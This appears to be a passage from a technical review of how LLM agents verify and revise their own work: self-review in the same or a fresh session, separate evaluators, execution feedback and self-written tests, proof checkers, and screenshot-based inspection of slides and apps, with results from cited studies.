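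A model can often reject a mistake inserted into a problem it would normally solve. Its own mistakes, however, tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak, and that weakness remains no matter who appears to have written the answer. For these three models, presenting their work as someone else's would have helped with at most about one error in nine.

Tsui calls 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, because a model may have the knowledge and still miss the error in both places. But some of the corrections may have been lucky second attempts, as Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis suspected in their own experiment. The samples are also small; the 4.3% is 6 errors out of 138.

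### Role, authorship and the pull of a wrong draft

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an agent is explicitly asked to check its reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's trace and kept only the tasks where the agent did not correct it within the next two turns. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's reply or a block of stored memory.

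Repeating the claim in one of these outside roles made the agent much more likely to say the claim was wrong. The best role for each model and task raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations, with 30 tasks in each. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the rate was 16.7% with the audit instruction alone and 70.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Putting the claim in brackets or tags without changing its role raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. Repeating the claim in the agent's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, and warning the agent that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

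But the agents' final answers did not improve significantly. They often recalculated and reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the agents lacked "addressability", the ability to pick out a line of their own reasoning as a statement they could reject. Models get much more practice responding to users and tools than to their own thoughts. An explicit rejection helps anyone who uses the trace to understand what went wrong, but it matters less to someone who only needs the answer. The harness also can't repeat a false claim in another role unless something has already identified it.

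*Self-Attribution Bias* comes closer to an agent's normal work, because its models rated code patches that they had written themselves. The researchers tested which patches worked and measured how well the ratings separated them from the failures, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings were more generous without a fresh context, and they rose most for failing patches.

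Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written a patch made little difference. The position of the patch didn't matter much by itself either, since Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was still 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier output. AUROC dropped when a model judged its own work in the same conversation where it had produced it. In a related test on insecure code, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. So reasoning models are much better at reconsidering a wrong answer, but they may still judge their own work too generously.

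A wrong draft can also lower a model's accuracy when another model wrote it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with an incorrect solution and told them to verify the solution before writing a new one. They chose fairly hard problems that strong open models solved on only some attempts. On competition mathematics, open models usually scored 10 to 20 points lower than when they started from scratch. On problems from AIME 2025, a single wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%.

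Accuracy still fell for most of the open models when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In the Game of 24, where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more than attempts made from scratch did. A reader with a fresh context is still subject to this effect if the harness puts the wrong draft in that context. An agent's stated thoughts can also sway verifiers.

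*AhaPro* (2026) tested whether two newer models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, would abandon wrong answers to rebuses (picture puzzles) if their earlier reasoning was removed. Once a model had settled on a wrong answer, the researchers deleted its reasoning but kept the picture, the task and a standard summary of the evidence. The models then kept their wrong answers less often, by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points. But they reached the right answer only slightly more often, so they must have replaced most of the abandoned answers with other wrong ones. Deleting the reasoning also led to more errors where the model had been right, which suggests that earlier reasoning can support a correct answer as well as keep a model from abandoning a mistake.

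### Reviewing in a fresh session

The obvious remedy is to have the model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review*, from March 2026, tests this and controls for the benefit of looking twice. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review each of the 30 pieces with planted errors three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total. A program matched the reported errors to the planted ones. In the table, precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

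| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Full production history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | Full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | Original request and finished piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session without the request | Finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

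The fresh session that saw only the finished piece did significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). Its lead over the fresh session that also saw the request was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057), and it did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session.

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later audited the records and found that, in one same-session run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, so he excluded the run. With that run included, all three differences would have been significant.

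The remaining result suggests that a reviewer's own previous review hinders it more than the history of producing the piece does. A first review with the full history did nearly as well as a fresh one, but a second review found fewer planted errors and reported more faults that matched none of them. The comparison is complicated by language, because the pieces and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while many of the fresh-session reviews were in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, or it may have lowered its score, since the matching program looked for Korean keywords.

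No condition found 30% of the planted errors, far below the near-perfect ratings in *Self-Attribution Bias*. But the tasks differ. Song's reviewers had to find each error, whereas a model can give a bad patch a low score without identifying what is wrong with it.

### A fresh session of the same model

A new session removes the conversation, but the reviewer still has the same training and knowledge gaps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared which planted errors different reviewers found. On average, two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 both found 52.2% of the errors that either found. The overlap between a fresh session and a same-session review was 59.9%, so there was no sign that changing the context led the model to find different errors. The overlap between a fresh Opus session and GPT-5.4, from another developer, was 46.1%.

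One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work. The outside reviewers also made false reports, some of which claimed that real features or tools did not exist.

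*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can remain lenient towards its own errors in a new context. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers, including its own. The prompt was the same whichever model had written the answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. This could be because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to judge the answer, or because models favour a familiar style.

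The problem extends to related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions from their own model family, and accepted more of them when the solver and verifier were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from using a verifier from another family.

However, a low detection rate on a model's own work is not always a sign of bias. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

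### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Developers who add a separate evaluator often give it new evidence as well. Anthropic described such a harness in March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies its designer as Prithvi Rajasekaran, who had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test to determine whether the work is good.

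The harness has three agents. A planner turns a short request into a full specification. A generator then builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also checks the server's responses and the database's contents.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. The contract for one sprint, on a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator tests the application against the contract and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed report.

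Rajasekaran first compared the harness with a single agent by having each build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the games didn't work because characters appeared but did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, though with rough physics and a wall that the player could not get past. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. It also attempted a bigger product, because its planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features.

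The evaluator needed a lot of work to become useful. In early runs, it found real faults, then decided they were not serious and approved the application anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious functions. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. Separating the evaluator from the generator did not by itself make it strict, because it was still an LLM judging an LLM's work. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

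With the next model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The generator could now do some tasks reliably by itself. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those tasks but still helped with harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

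The comparison with a single agent changed the reader and the evidence together, and also changed the planning, the agreed criteria and the amount of computation. Even the faulty record button doesn't show that the browser was necessary, because a careful reader of the code might have noticed the missing recording function. A closer test would let the generator operate its own application in the browser and grade it against the same contract. DeepPresenter makes a similar comparison for slides, between an agent that checks its own work and an independent critic.

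## Feedback from running code

Rajasekaran's evaluator had to operate a whole application to find its faults. To test a single function, the harness can run it on an input with a known correct output and compare the function's output with the correct one. This takes a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on how lenient a judge is. But an agent working alone often has to supply the correct output itself.

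### The code-run-repair loop

In the code-run-repair loop, an agent writes a program and the harness runs it, usually on a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. If the program crashes or returns the wrong output, the harness adds the error message or the failed test to the agent's context. The agent works out the cause and rewrites the program. The loop continues until all the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts.

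Suppose the task is a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Once the list is in order, the median is the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the length is even. An agent writes this in Python:

```python
def median(nums):
    s = sorted(nums)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Positions in a Python list start at 0, and `//` divides and rounds down. Given `[3, 1, 2]`, the function sorts the list and correctly returns 2, the number in position 1. Given `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, it returns 3, the number in position 2, but the median is 2.5.

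Running code produces several kinds of feedback. If the agent leaves out a bracket, Python can't run the file and reports a line number. A syntax or compiler error like this proves that the program breaks the rules of the language and gives at least a rough location. A function that indexes into an empty list crashes with the message "list index out of range" and the number of the line that failed. This shows where the program stopped, but the right fix depends on what the task requires for an empty list.

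Suppose a median function returns the larger of the two middle numbers, instead of their average, when a list has even length. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it returns 3 instead of 2.5 and fails the test. If the expected output is right, the failure proves that the function is wrong on that input, but it doesn't identify the faulty line. Passing a test doesn't prove that the function is right on any other input. This function would pass every test on lists of odd length, and it would also pass on `[1, 2, 2, 9]`, because the two middle numbers are equal.

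An agent could also find the fault by rereading the code. The function treats all lists alike, so a reader who remembers the rule for even lengths can see that it is missing. But the reader has to think of even lengths, as does anyone who picks test inputs by hand. A program that generates random lists will soon produce one of even length. Property-based testing runs the function on such lists and checks a property that should hold for all of them, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct medians. For example, changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median, but this function returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 10]` and −2 for `[-1, -2, -3, -10]`.

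Current models probably wouldn't make this mistake. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each write a median function three times, and all six versions were right. But both models failed every time on a function that restricts a number to a range, because they never checked whether the lower limit was above the upper one, a case the request hadn't mentioned.

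### Training a model to use the feedback

Models do not automatically make good use of a failed test. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), short for reinforcement learning from execution feedback, studied this with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming competition problems.

Each problem had public tests, often only one, and a larger set of private tests. The model wrote a program and the harness ran it on the public tests. If any failed, the harness gave the model the input, the expected output and what its program had returned, or the error message if it had crashed. The model had up to three attempts. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every public and private test and −1 if it failed any. A response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2, and a further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its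 original behaviour. Because the private tests stayed hidden, the model couldn't get a reward of 1 by writing code that just returned the expected outputs it had been shown.

The researchers compared this loop with three independent attempts at the same problem, so that both methods used the same number of programs. These are the shares of test problems solved:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
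|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, seeing the failed test was worth about as much as starting again. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program, even though the feedback pointed out its errors. After training, they made larger changes and repaired more of their errors. (The paper's text gives 38.0% for the trained 70B model, where its tables give 40.1%. The gain is large either way.)

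The improvement could have come from the content of the feedback, or from a habit of trying something different each time. To find out, the researchers ran a wrong solution to an unrelated problem on that problem's tests, and showed the trained models the resulting errors in place of the real feedback. The models then repaired far fewer of their programs. The chance that a single run ended in a correct program fell, and it fell further when the models had more attempts.

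However, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. Models given useless feedback still produced varied programs, some of which were correct. They also still received accurate pass/fail information, because the harness requested another attempt only when the last program had failed its real public tests. The experiment therefore shows the value of the details in the feedback beyond that of the pass/fail result.

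Neither model learned the same skill by imitation. Fine-tuning them on 313,639 successful conversations from the 70B model did not improve their results on the test problems. Reinforcement learning without execution feedback raised the 8B model's score only to 10.9%. That run also removed the early stop, so it too changed both the details and the verdict.

These are 2024 models. More recently, *MURPHY* (2025) adds execution feedback to GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for LLMs, so that training can reward a failed program that leads to a successful repair. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has a model predict its program's output without running it, so the feedback is still the model's own reasoning, even when it is formatted as a test result. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and CWM, scored lower with this method in their publicly released form. They often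 predicted the output wrongly, and they ignored the feedback.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) uses execution feedback to fix faults that users have reported in real software. It runs tests that reproduce the fault and gives the agent a diagnosis of what happened during the run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such reports, it resolved 75.7%, which was 2.0 and 3.9 percentage points more than two simpler agents. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it led by 8.0 to 8.9 points. It also cost more, at $0.43 per report on SWE-bench Verified against $0.23 and $0.22 for the simpler agents, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

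### Tests that the agent writes itself

CodeContests comes with tests, but new software often has none. The agent can write its own tests, but then a failure may mean that either the program or the test is wrong.

Reflexion worked this way on programming problems in 2023, with up to six tests per problem. Shinn and colleagues found that 1.4% of the programs that passed their own tests were wrong on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 16.3% on MBPP, a similar set. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. The opposite error was more common. Of the programs that failed their own tests, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues considered this error less harmful, because an agent that recognises a bad test can leave its program alone, whereas the agent stops once a wrong program passes.

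Models often fail to recognise bad tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each problem and revise their programs for two rounds. The table gives the share of programs that passed HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. "Verdict" means the model was told only that its program had failed, and "details" means it was also given the input, expected output and actual output.

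| Model | First program | Official tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own inputs, intermediate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Feedback from official tests helped every model, partly because a correct program passes them and is left unchanged. Feedback from tests the models wrote themselves made every model worse, and detailed results did more damage than a pass-or-fail verdict alone. The details can include a wrong expected output, which the model then changes its program to match.

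The quality of the tests explains most of this. On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were correct, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests were free of errors, and a correct program fails any set that contains an error. If 90 of 100 programs are correct and the faulty sets are spread evenly across all 100, about 37 correct programs fail their tests, along with at most 10 incorrect ones, so most of the programs that fail are correct.

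The balance between false alarms and real failures changes when the problems are harder. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, only 46% of GPT-4o's first programs were right. If the same share of test sets were bad, they would produce about 19 false alarms per 100 programs, against up to 54 real failures. Verdicts from its own tests raised GPT-4o's pass rate there to 49.1%. They did not change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and lowered the other two models' scores. As with prompted revision of reasoning, an agent that is usually right has more correct answers that revision could break.

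The last column of the table covers a method that runs code without relying on the expected outputs. The harness ran each program on the model's test inputs and recorded the variables before and after each block of code. It gave the model these values but no pass or fail result, so the model had to judge whether the program was right. For the faulty median function, the model would receive the sorted list `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, the position 2 and the result 3, and would have to recognise that 3 is not the median. Models are better at writing valid inputs than at predicting outputs (97.6% against 89.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval), so this method keeps the test inputs and discards the less reliable predicted outputs.

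Inspecting intermediate states avoided most of the losses but produced only small gains. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gains in the last column are one extra problem solved for each of three models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three fewer. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The model's observations are now accurate, but it must again notice the error itself.

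Newer models still write bad tests. Haeri and Ghelichi had several models write tests for 48 short functions, 30 of which were faulty. The models saw only the written request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. GPT-5.5's tests caught 93% of the faulty functions but also rejected 56% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected no correct functions but caught only half of the faulty ones. When given a list of the rules each function had to follow, both models wrote tests that caught every faulty function and rejected no correct ones.

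A bad test can also spoil the repair. One task was to write a duration in seconds as text, with "1h" for exactly an hour. When the tester didn't have the rule about leaving out zeros, it expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repairs moved the program towards that answer. None of the final programs were right in that case, but all of them were when the tester had the rules.

It is less clear how much an agent's own tests matter in real repositories. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. The files contained far more commands that print values than commands that check a result automatically. On the issues it solved with the help of test files,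 Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print commands and 5 checks. The agents were free to choose how to test, and they mostly inspected what the program did, much as the models in the 2025 experiment did with intermediate states.

The researchers then asked two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of issues each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With test files, GPT-5.2 solved 27 new issues but failed on 27 it had previously solved. Without them, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer issues. The uncertainty range includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the repository's existing tests or short commands, so the experiment did not compare running code with only reading it.

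### One misreading in both code and test

Suppose the agent believes that the median of an even-length list is the higher of the two middle numbers. It writes the function above and then a test that expects 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`. The test covers the even-length case, where the function is wrong, but it passes. Running the code accurately shows the agent what the function returns, but the agent wrongly believes that result is correct, so running the same test again can't help.

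An agent that has already written the code is especially likely to write such a test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They left out the programs with the most obvious faults. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

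That comparison changes both whether the conversation is fresh and what the model can see, but another of their experiments separates the two. In a fresh conversation, the models received either the description alone or the description with the faulty program. Adding the program lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 11.7 points lost by working in the original conversation. So a fresh conversation did not help if the model could still see the code. When the models could see the code, the description made hardly any difference, which suggests that they based the expected outputs on what the program did.

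Asking the models to reason first, or to check their tests afterwards, produced more tests but did not make up for the loss. The tests from each method also ran about the same proportion of the code. Tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less often than most of the others but detected more faults. The other tests often reached the fault without having the right expected output to expose it.

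Haeri and Ghelichi found the same effect with 24 faulty functions. Tests written from the request alone caught 7 of the faults, but tests written from the request and the code caught none. When the tester also had the list of rules, its tests caught all 24, with or without the code. A written rule that contradicts the code gives the tester a reason not to copy the code's behaviour.

The same paper compared this with rereading. When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its own 24 functions without running any code, it broke three that had been right and fixed none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed three, and Claude Opus 4.8 made no net difference. On the core tasks, tests written from the rules led to a correct program every time. But when the models reread their code, they had only the original request, which did not mention the rules they had broken. Much of the tests' advantage therefore comes from the rules.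 A fair comparison would provide the rules in both cases.

It is also unclear how well this works on ordinary software. In Haeri and Ghelichi's core tasks, a person had already written down the edge cases that the models tended to miss. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to derive the rules from the request, its tests found only 47% of the faults. A prompt that stressed error conditions raised this to 100%, but then the tests rejected a third of the correct functions. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that basing the expected outputs on a description of the intended behaviour improved fault detection but did not make the tests reliable.

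A developer can also check whether tests and programs that a model has written independently agree. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses this to discard bad tests. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 28 required behaviour that wasn't in the specification, and a program written from the same specification will usually fail such a test. But 15 of the tests came from misunderstanding what the function was supposed to do. If the model misunderstands the specification in the same way when it writes the program, the program will pass the bad test and the test won't be discarded.

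### Proof checkers

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, check each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. An agent can use a proof checker the way it uses tests. It submits a proof, the checker reports the first step that doesn't follow and what remains to be proved there, and the agent tries again.

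Lean's verdict on a proof is much more reliable than a model judge's. Shao and colleagues had to train a second model to stop their verifier from inventing flaws in proofs. Lean needs no such training because a small core program makes the final decision by applying the rules of Lean's logic. Unless that core has a fault, a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement from the stated assumptions.

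The agent may also prove the wrong statement. Suppose it wants to prove that its median function is correct, and requires that for every non-empty list, at least half of the numbers are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. This is an accepted definition of a median, and the faulty function satisfies it. For `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, the function returns 3, and three of the four numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. The agent could therefore write a valid proof, and Lean would correctly accept it, although the user wanted the average of the two middle numbers.

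Smaller details of the formal language can have the same effect. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so even a flawless proof doesn't establish anything about the original problem.

The agent can look for such errors by rereading the formal statement and comparing it with the request, or by testing the statement on examples. For the median, one example is enough to expose the error, because the statement accepts 3 as the answer for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`. But the agent will recognize the error only if it knows the correct answer is 2.5.

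## Feedback from rendered slides, pages and images

No program can decide in general whether a slide looks right, so the agent or another model has to look at a screenshot and judge it. A test or a proof checker, by contrast, returns a pass or fail result.

### Faults that appear on rendering

An agent writes web pages and slides in HTML, charts in plotting code, and diagrams in languages such as TikZ, which draws figures for scientific papers. The people who use the work see only the rendered output. The renderer also determines details that the code doesn't specify, such as the line breaks that made the text on the sales slide overflow.

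Overflow can be hard to notice on slides. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo et al., 2026) tells its slide-making agent to fix the size of each slide, for example at 1280 by 720 pixels, and to hide whatever falls outside. A line that doesn't fit then disappears, and the audience may not know it is missing. Other faults also look harmless in the code. Two text boxes can have sensible positions and still overlap because one of them grew. An image can be missing because the code gives a plausible path to a file that isn't there. White text over a photograph may be easy to read against dark trees but impossible against the sky.

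An agent can find some of these faults without looking at an image. A program can check whether the image file exists, get the height of a block of text from a browser, and calculate the contrast between two plain colours. White text over a photograph and an arrow that cuts through a label are harder to check this way. The agent can therefore receive feedback on rendered work as text or as pixels, and an experiment that provides both at once can't show which helped.

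Drawings are especially hard to judge from their code. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a TikZ drawing of a shark. From the code alone, GPT-4 took it for an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 for a seagull. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), the newest systems that turn pictures into code differ from all earlier ones in that they feed the rendered result back to the model.

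### How DeepPresenter inspects its slides

DeepPresenter, which appeared in February 2026, creates presentations using two agents that run on the same model. The Researcher searches for material and writes the presentation's text in Markdown, a simple text format, with paths to the images it has collected. The Presenter chooses colours, fonts and a layout to suit the topic, then writes each slide as a separate HTML file.

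Each agent has its own inspection tool. The Researcher's tool reads the manuscript, checks that every image file exists, and returns a text report. The report gives the number of slides and the language, with warnings about duplicate images and missing image descriptions. The Presenter's tool opens a slide in a browser and returns a picture of it.

After an inspection, the agent writes a thought about any defects it noticed, edits the file and can inspect it again. Zheng and colleagues call this "environment-grounded reflection". They argue that an agent that reflects only on its HTML or its reasoning can't detect defects that arise on rendering, because it isn't examining what the audience will see.

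To test this, they switched off inspection and had the system make presentations for 128 tasks. A program scored how many of the user's constraints on slide count, language and aspect ratio each presentation met, and GPT-5 scored the content and the visual style. Each of these three scores is out of 5, and the average weights them equally. The researchers ran the test with Gemini 3 Pro and with DeepPresenter-9B, a small model they had fine-tuned on 802 records of Gemini 3 Pro doing the same job.

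| Model | Inspection | Constraints | Content | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | On | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Off | 4.52 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| DeepPresenter-9B | On | 4.77 | 3.52 | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| DeepPresenter-9B | Off | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.82 |

Inspection helped both models, but the scores only weakly support the claim about pixels. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's constraint score fell by 0.18 and its style score by only 0.06. For both models, constraints account for about half of the fall in the average. An agent can count slides and identify their language without seeing them, and the Researcher's tool reports both as text. Of the constraints, only the aspect ratio has much to do with the rendered picture. The experiment switched off both tools together, so much of the benefit may have come from the text report.

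The style score could also understate what the pictures contributed. GPT-5 may give a twelve-slide presentation the same score even if a line is cut off on one slide. A better test would switch off only the Presenter's tool and have people count the visible defects.

Without inspection, the 9B model lost about three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Weaker models may need inspection more, but the 9B model was also trained on examples full of inspections, and removing the tool may have hurt it for that reason alone.

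The scores have no error bars, so a difference as small as 0.06 may be noise. The researchers checked GPT-5's judgments by having two graduate students rate 32 presentations. Like GPT-5, the students rated DeepPresenter (4.22) above Gamma, a commercial product (4.09). But they compared complete systems and didn't rate any presentations made without inspection.

### An independent critic with the same screenshots

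When Zheng and colleagues generated training examples for the 9B model, they compared two ways of checking the work. In one, the agent inspected its work and judged the result itself. In the other, a separate critic judged the result in a fresh context after each inspection. Both were Gemini 3 Pro, and the critic received the same observation as the agent, along with the manuscript or HTML. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of having a separate judge.

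The critic wrote in the first person, starting with "I noticed on this slide…" and following with "I will…". The harness added this criticism to the agent's context as if it were the agent's own thought. A model trained on the resulting record would learn to produce such criticism itself.

Across 300 runs, the critic reported 308 layout defects, such as overlapping elements, while agents checking their own work reported 212. The critic also reported more rendering defects, such as blank slides (101, compared with 43). Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent tends to explain away the faults in its own work, even when it has a picture of them.

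However, they counted only what each checker reported, not how many reports were false alarms, so a critic that complained about everything would have scored even higher. False alarms are a real possibility, since fewer than a third of the faults that Song's reviewers reported matched a planted error. The critic also had more specific instructions. Its prompt listed what to look for, including low contrast, images that failed to load, and hidden or overflowing text, while the Presenter was only prompted to reflect on the current state and plan its next steps.

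Some indirect evidence suggests that the extra reports were useful. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model separately on 300 self-checked runs and on 300 runs with the critic. Its average score rose from 3.82 to 3.94 with the self-checked runs and to 4.02 with the critic runs. If most of the extra reports had been false, the critic runs should have been no better for training, though the difference of 0.08 on 128 tasks is small.

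The finished system makes presentations without the critic. Zheng and colleagues left it out because of the extra cost, and because an agent doesn't always follow the criticism it receives.

### Screenshots compared with revision from code

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence on finding and repairing faults in desktop programs. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rebuild 984 applications from screenshots and written instructions. Their system, VF-Coder, has a planner, an operator that runs the program and clicks through it while looking at the screen, and a fixer that edits the code. A script then operated each finished program and checked its elements, colours and layout. A program counted as a success only if it passed every check.

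In the text-only version, the system looked for faults by reading the source code and running commands. In another version, the operator looked for faults on the screen but passed only a written description to the fixer. In the full version, the fixer also received a screenshot of the fault.

| Evidence for finding faults | Evidence for repairing them | Programs that passed | Visual similarity (0 to 1) | Cost per program |
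|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | None | 21.68% | 0.428 | $0.015 |
| Text | Text | 24.79% | 0.519 | $0.135 |
| Screen | Text | 27.64% | 0.539 | $0.196 |
| Screen | Screen and text | 28.29% | 0.558 | $0.206 |

Text-only revision repaired about 31 more programs than it broke. Looking for faults on the screen added about 28 successes, and showing the screenshot to the fixer added only 6. Seeing the program therefore seems to have helped more with finding faults than with repairing them. Text feedback was enough to deal with the worst failures, cutting the share of programs that wouldn't start from a quarter to about 3%.

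Visual feedback may not explain all of the 28, because the operator also clicked on things. A broken button can look normal, so the fault appears only when the button is clicked. An agent could find that fault without pictures if a tool reported the program's state as text after each click. The study's finer scores might have shown which kinds of fault the operator exposed, but some of them look like a copying error. In the version with a written description, the scores for colours and clicks match those of a different coding agent, Cursor CLI, to two decimal places.

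In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) tested web pages generated from users' written requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised a screenshot of each page without seeing the code. The model that wrote the page then turned this criticism into advice about the code and rewrote the page. A judge model scored each version out of 10 on how well it met the request, how good it looked, and its code.

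With a 14-billion-parameter model as the writer, one round of visual criticism and revision raised the average score over 600 pages from 5.24 to 5.56, a gain of 6.2%. When the same model revised its pages without criticism, the gain was 1.5%. The paper attributes the difference to the visual critic. But the critic, Sonnet, was also a much stronger model than the writer, and the paper did not test Sonnet criticising the code without a screenshot. Some or all of the difference could have come from the stronger model's advice, with or without the screenshot.

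The paper's headline gain of 17.8% is less reliable because it uses the best of the original and three revisions, picked by the same judge that provides the reported scores. If the judge's scores vary at random, the highest of the four will tend to be too high.

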